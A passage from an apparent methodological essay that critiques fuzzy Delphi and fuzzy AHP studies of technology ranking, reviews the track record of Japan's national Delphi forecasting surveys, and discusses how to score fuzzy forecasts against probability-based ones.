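Only the first step was fuzzy, and in that step a single low rating could decide whether a criterion was kept. The printed scores imply an average middle value of 0.68 for "technical resource availability" and 0.70 for "generics of technology" (whether the whole industry can use it). Technical resources scored 0.56 and was dropped, while generics scored 0.63 and was kept. Most of the gap arose because at least one of the 11 experts had rated technical resources as unimportant, which lowered the bottom corner of its fuzzy number from 0.3 to 0.1. If each corner had been averaged across the experts, technical resources would have scored at least 0.64 and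 been kept. Shen and colleagues also argue that a firm committed to OLED would find the resources anyway, which is a more convincing reason for the deletion than the score.

The two criteria added late received 31 percent of the weight, although the panel had never rated them in the fuzzy stage. Support from technical staff had the largest weight of all, 0.211, and financial risk the third largest, 0.098. The layout also favoured support from technical staff, which was the only criterion under its heading and so kept all of that heading's weight, whereas seven criteria of technological merit shared 0.163.

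Shen and colleagues report no sensitivity test, and readers can't run one because the paper gives only each field's total score. They cite a 2004 industry yearbook to support the result. Agreement with the yearbook is evidence that the ranking matched informed opinion at the time, but the panel may well have read the same yearbook. Shen, Lin and Tzeng (2010) also applied fuzzy Delphi to the OLED case, followed by a different weighting method that allows criteria to influence one another. Comparing the two models could show how stable the ranking is, but both rely on expert opinion from the same period.

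The study ranked active-matrix screens well above passive-matrix ones, and active-matrix screens have since become standard in expensive phones. But the study was about what Taiwan's makers should develop, and South Korean and Chinese firms make most of these screens. No one can observe how Taiwan's makers would have fared with a different choice.

### Carbon capture in Iran

In *A fuzzy hierarchical analysis process for priority setting and resource allocation*, Fattahipour and Azin (2025) ranked eight technologies for capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground for the Pars Special Economic Energy Zone, an Iranian oil and gas centre. They used fuzzy AHP without a fuzzy Delphi stage. They took eight criteria from the literature and interviews and screened none out by score.

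The panel had 61 members: 5 senior executives and policymakers, 16 middle managers, 23 specialists and 17 senior engineers. Each had to make 252 comparisons, 28 between criteria and 28 between technologies on each of the eight criteria. The researchers turned the answers into triangular fuzzy numbers, calculated fuzzy weights for each expert and defuzzified them. They then combined the experts' results with a weighted geometric mean. The project manager set each expert's weight according to how well that person knew each technology.

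| Technology | Stage of the process | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced oil recovery (pumping the gas into oil fields to extract more oil) | Storage | 15.5% |
| Sorbents | Capture | 14.9% |
| Solvents | Capture | 14.9% |
| Enhanced gas recovery | Storage | 14.3% |
| Compression | Compression | 14.3% |
| Pipelines | Transport | 11.0% |
| Membranes | Capture | 10.1% |
| Rail and road trucks | Transport | 4.9% |

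The top five technologies are within 1.25 percentage points of each other, and an equal split would give every technology 12.5 percent. Sorbents lead solvents by 0.03 points. Fattahipour and Azin don't report the criteria weights, the spread of the experts' answers or a sensitivity test, so readers can't tell whether the panel really preferred the first technology to the fifth.

A more serious problem is that the eight technologies are not all alternatives to one another. A project that captures the gas at one site and stores it at another also has to compress and move it. A planner who funded only the top four would have two capture methods and two storage options, but no compression or transport. The useful comparisons are between technologies at the same stage, such as pipelines and trucks. The ranking is clear for transport, but the two leading capture methods are nearly tied.

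Fattahipour and Azin also turn the weights directly into shares of the budget. A weight reflects how attractive the experts find a technology, but a budget also has to reflect what the technology costs. If a pipeline needs 30 percent of the money, it can't be built with 11 percent. They say that they applied the method successfully, but they seem to mean that it produced a set of shares, since they don't describe any spending by the zone.

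### Rankings that experts confirm

Other studies are even harder to check against later events. Lucheng, Xin and Wenguang (2010), in *Research on emerging technology selection and assessment by technology foresight*, assessed the industrial potential of nine emerging technologies, but in their abstract they call the leading ones only "technology 1" and "technology 2". Aghaee, Aghaee and Memarzadeh, in *Using Fuzzy Delphi and Fuzzy AHP to Determine Key Technology Selection Criteria*, asked ten experts how a police organisation should choose technology. The resulting ranking put political problems first, ahead of economic attractiveness. Because it ranks criteria rather than technologies, the later success or failure of a technology would not directly test it.

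When researchers report accuracy, its meaning depends on what they compare the results with. Namdarzadegan and Bozorgi Amiri, in *Development of a Decision Support Framework for Best Fitting Smart Technologies*, combined type-2 fuzzy AHP with a neural network to advise small firms, using data from 15 firms and 10 specialists. The Internet of Things ranked first, followed by blockchain and artificial intelligence. They report that their model explains 95.6 percent of the variation in the target values, compared with 87.2 percent for fuzzy TOPSIS. But they based those targets on experts' views of how desirable each technology was, so the figure measures how well the model reproduces those views and doesn't show whether the experts were right.

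They ran a sensitivity test, and the ranking was the same in an optimistic, a probable and a pessimistic scenario. Neither of the two longer studies offers as much. The ranking could still be wrong, though, if every scenario uses the same mistaken ratings.

Hsu, Lee and Kreng (2010), in *The application of Fuzzy Delphi Method and Fuzzy AHP*, studied the choice of technology for recycling waste lubricating oil, which allows a better comparison. They note that a review committee from universities, industry and government normally makes such choices. A researcher could give the same options to a committee and to a panel using the paper's two-stage procedure, and later compare how the two choices turned out.

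In *Strategic Roadmap for Prioritizing Industry 4.0 Technologies in Manufacturing*, Aoufi and Aksa (2025) have the firm rank factory technologies with fuzzy AHP or fuzzy TOPSIS, then test the leading ones in a pilot or simulation before committing to them. This protects the firm from buying something that doesn't work, but it can't reveal a good technology that was ranked too low, because the firm doesn't test the low-ranked ones.

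### What it would take to check a ranking

To learn whether a ranking was good, a planner needs to know how the rejected options would have performed. Sometimes another company or country tries them. Otherwise, the planner can fund the top few options and one or two chosen at random from the rest of the list. If the random picks do as well as the leaders, the ranking added little. Funding the random picks costs money in the short run, and a planner who trusts the panel will resent it.

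One ranking also provides very little evidence. There are 20 ways to choose three fields from six, so if the study's top three OLED fields later proved the most valuable, a random ranking would have had a one in 20 chance of picking the same three. A fair test of fuzzy ranking methods would need dozens of studies that recorded their options, scores and criteria for success in advance. It would also need a simple method for comparison, such as an unweighted average of ordinary ratings.

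Forecasts of dates are easier to check in principle, since the event either happens by the date or doesn't. Ishikawa and colleagues checked their fuzzy forecasts only against an ordinary Delphi survey, so the accuracy of past Delphi forecasts matters too.

### How accurate ordinary Delphi has been

Rowe and Wright counted 12 studies that favoured Delphi over simply combining people's separate answers, and two that did not. This evidence is less decisive than the count suggests, because only five of the 12 reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may describe the same data. The other seven gave qualified support, for example because Delphi did better on most questions but not by a significant margin. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties and one study in which the result depended on the task.

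Two of the individual results bear on technology forecasting. In one, Delphi panels became more accurate over the rounds at predicting when an event would occur, but not at predicting whether it would. Organisers of technology surveys usually ask when an event will occur and often assume that it will. This result suggests that repeated rounds do little to correct that assumption. In the other, Delphi was more accurate than meetings on almanac questions, such as the diameter of a planet, but less accurate on forecasts, though the forecasts may have been harder.

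Experimenters use almanac questions because they can check the answers the same day. Researchers cannot test a forecast for 2045 until that year. Few research projects run long enough to test such long-range forecasts, but the Japanese government's forecasting programme has.

### Japan's surveys, twenty years on

Japan has run a national Delphi survey on science and technology about every five years since 1971, looking some 30 years ahead. The first five surveys covered 4,320 topics, though some topics appear in more than one survey, and each survey drew between 1,316 and 2,482 responses. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that 12 expert panels reassessed these topics around 2009 and judged about 70 percent of them fully or partly realised.

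The next table shows how far each survey's topics had been realised roughly 20 years later. The figures come from *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of the surveys' success rate by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (IFENG). The last column is recalculated with each partly realised topic counted as half.

| Survey | Judged in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | With "partly" as half |
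|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 52.5% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 45.5% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 43.5% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 39% |

The success rate of the fifth survey is therefore 10, 39 or 68 percent, depending on how one counts "partially realized" topics. The panels sometimes applied that label generously. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the survey that came more than five years early, all rated "partially realized". One was that people's combined efforts would help balance the earth's heat budget, and another was that scientists would clarify the neurobiological basis of human emotion.

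The survey topics changed as full realisation fell from 28 to 10 percent, so the fall does not mean that the experts got worse. IFENG points out that later surveys asked more often about scientific explanations and about the spread of a technology through society, which is hard to judge and tends to end up as partly realised. The topics also became more distant, with those that respondents expected in the short term falling from 24 percent of the first survey to under 2 percent of the fifth.

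None of these figures measures how accurate the forecast dates were. The panels did not compare predicted with actual years, because they often could not say in which year something had come about. A topic forecast for 1980 that arrived in 1988 therefore counts as a success in the 1989 check. The shares do show that the organisers mostly listed things that were achievable within a few decades. This is useful to a planner, but it is a smaller achievement than forecasting when those things would happen.

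The 20-year checks still give some evidence about dates. Between 20 and 30 percent of the topics forecast for a later date had already happened, at least in part. Respondents to the fifth survey were far too cautious about the life sciences, where 29 of the 46 topics they expected after 2010 had arrived in some form by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics had come early.

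For other topics, the expected dates kept moving later. The table shows when each survey expected effective ways of preventing cancer from spreading through the body. Where there are two dates, the topic appeared under two fields.

| Survey | Forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |

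Over 15 years, the forecast date moved 14 to 18 years later. The respondents seem to have answered "in about 17 years" each time, so averaging their answers more carefully, with or without fuzzy numbers, would not have helped.

Respondents to the sixth survey made the opposite error. They expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the survey. Yokoo attributes the error to the use of a median, which can hide a far-sighted minority. A min-max triangle would have kept the earliest answer on this topic, but it would have done the same on every other topic, and the planner would have had no way of knowing which early answers to take seriously.

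The checks have since become more rigorous. For topics from the fifth to seventh surveys, IFENG (2023) looked for published evidence that each had happened and sent questionnaires to experts only where that evidence was inconclusive. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy added data from a twelfth survey in 2025, according to *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (岸本 and 富澤, 2025), which traces the surveys' forecasts about artificial intelligence. Japan's results include the medians and quartiles of the experts' dates, so researchers could build triangular fuzzy numbers from the old surveys and test them against what has happened since, without waiting decades to check a new panel's forecasts.

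### Why a fuzzy forecast is hard to score

If a panel's forecast for a new reactor is the triangular fuzzy number (2028, 2038, 2048), the year 2035 has membership 0.7. The triangle can be converted into a probability in more than one way, as with the textbook panel's computer forecast.

| Reading | What it gives for 2035 |
|---|---|
| Rescale the triangle to a probability distribution and take the single year | About a 7 percent chance of arrival in 2035 |
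| Rescale it and add up everything before 2035 | A 24.5 percent chance of arrival by 2035 |
| Treat memberships as degrees of possibility | A chance of arrival by 2035 of anything from 0 to 70 percent |

The Brier score is a common measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70 percent expects to score 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by saying either 50 or 90 percent.

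If the reactor arrives by 2035, the 24.5 percent forecast scores 0.57, which is poor, while misreading the membership as a 70 percent probability gives 0.09, which is excellent. If the reactor comes later, the first reading scores 0.06 and the second 0.49. The same panel with the same triangle therefore looks skilled or incompetent depending on a conversion the experts never saw. Anyone who wants to score fuzzy forecasts has to settle the conversion before the event, and preferably before the survey, so that the experts know what their answers will mean.

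On the third reading, as possibility, ranges like the alpha-cut at 0.2, here 2030 to 2046, should contain the true date at least 80 percent of the time. Proving this wrong takes many forecasts, such as a hundred. A panel could pass this test by always drawing very wide triangles, so statisticians penalise width. For an 80 percent range, they add the width to ten times the distance by which the true date falls outside it.

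If a second panel answers (2030, 2035, 2040), its cut at 0.2 runs from 2031 to 2039. If the reactor arrives in 2036, the first panel scores 16 and the second, which was more precise, scores 8. If it arrives in 2042, the first panel still scores 16 and the second scores 8 + 10 × 3 = 38. These scores treat the cut as an 80 percent range, which is fair only if the organisers asked the panels for an 80 percent range.

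### Probability or possibility?

An old dispute underlies the choice of conversion. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued that probability is the only satisfactory way to describe uncertainty. His argument supposes that someone assigns numbers to events and that a scoring rule penalises each number once the outcome is known. He showed that, for a wide class of rules, some other set of numbers would have scored better whatever happened, unless the original numbers were probabilities or could be converted to probabilities by a fixed formula.

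In the reactor example, under the possibility reading, "by 2035" has degree 0.7 and "after 2035" has degree 1, because the peak of the triangle lies after 2035. The table gives the total Brier score for both statements.

| Degrees for "by 2035" and "after 2035" | Score if it arrives by 2035 | Score if it arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 1 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.245 |

The second pair adds up to 1, as probabilities must, and does better in both cases, although the improvement used no knowledge of reactors.

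Peter Cheeseman, an artificial intelligence researcher, defended probability on similar lines and extended the defence to vague words. If people disagree about whether a promising result is "high", one can ask how probable it is that a speaker would call it that. On this view, a membership of 0.7 describes how people use the word, and ordinary probability can handle it. The surveys of words described earlier come close to this in practice, because they set a value's membership by counting the people who include it.

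Zadeh replied that possibility and probability measure different things, and gave the example of how many eggs a man called Hans eats for breakfast. Hans could easily eat three, so three has possibility 1, but he seldom does, so its probability may be only 0.1. Anything impossible is also improbable, however, and Zadeh regarded the two theories as complementary.

Dubois and Henri Prade made the idea more exact by treating a degree of possibility as an upper limit on a probability. They thereby answer the scoring argument by rejecting its first step. The pair 0.7 and 1 means "at most 70 percent" and "at most 100 percent", so it is a mistake to score these limits as point forecasts. They also stress that possibility can represent ignorance, since an expert who knows nothing about the reactor can give every year a possibility of 1. With probabilities, the same expert would have to spread 100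 percent over the years, and an even spread would look just like the answer of someone with good evidence that all the years are equally likely.

Both sides have a point, but about different parts of a technology study. Dubois and Prade are right that an expert's ignorance can be worth recording. But a planner deciding whether to build a reactor test site eventually has to act as though the chance were a particular figure, or at least above or below some threshold, and a range of "between 0 and 70 percent" may be too wide for that.

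Scoring also has to allow for vague outcomes, such as "reliable weather forecasts" in the RAND survey. The Japanese panels could not sort their topics into just "realised" and "not realised", so they added a middle category, "partly realised". That category is a degree of truth, and more time or data would not always turn it into a yes or a no. A scorer can give such a topic an outcome of 0.5 and apply the Brier formula as before, treating the forecast as a prediction of how far the topic will have been realised. Cheeseman's approach would keep the yes or no outcome and forecast the probability that a panel in 2045 will judge the topic realised. This also works, provided the organisers say in advance who the judges will be.

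### Asking for probabilities

Instead of converting fuzzy answers, researchers can ask for probabilities from the start, as the RAND panels did in 1964. People are not naturally good at giving probabilities, so Rowe and Wright offer advice on how to ask for them.

- **Ask for frequencies where possible.** In one survey, 80 percent of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70 percent or better, although as few as 33 percent of new businesses survive. A better question is how many out of a hundred such businesses do. For technology, an organiser might ask how many of ten drugs at this stage of testing reach patients within eight years.
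- **Ask indirectly.** The organiser describes an urn with 1,000 red and blue balls, and changes the mix until the expert would as soon bet on drawing a red ball as on the event. The share of red balls is then the probability, and the expert never has to name one.
- **Check that the answers fit together.** The chances that an event will and will not happen should add up to 100 percent. With more than two outcomes, people's figures often add up to more.
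- **Don't start with the middle.** People who first name a median tend to stay close to it and give too narrow a range. Someone collecting triangular fuzzy numbers could also use this advice and ask for the earliest and latest dates before the most plausible one.

Asking experts for probabilities lets the organiser see which forecasts were wrong and which experts have been right before, though it does not make the experts better informed. Rowe and Wright doubt that such checks are often practical. Objective records of forecasting skill exist mainly for repetitive tasks such as weather forecasting, and where they exist, there is usually enough data for a statistical model that needs no experts.

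An organiser can partly check a panel's long-range forecasts by adding questions that events will settle within a year or two, such as whether a prototype will pass a certain test. The outcomes show whether the panel's 80 percent ranges contain the truth 80 percent of the time. If they contain it only half the time, the planner can widen the ranges for the distant questions. This assumes that people are about as overconfident about 2045 as they are about next year, which may not be true. The individual answers to Japan's early surveys, if anyone has kept them, would be a good way to test this assumption, since many respondents dated some topics a few years ahead and others a few decades ahead.
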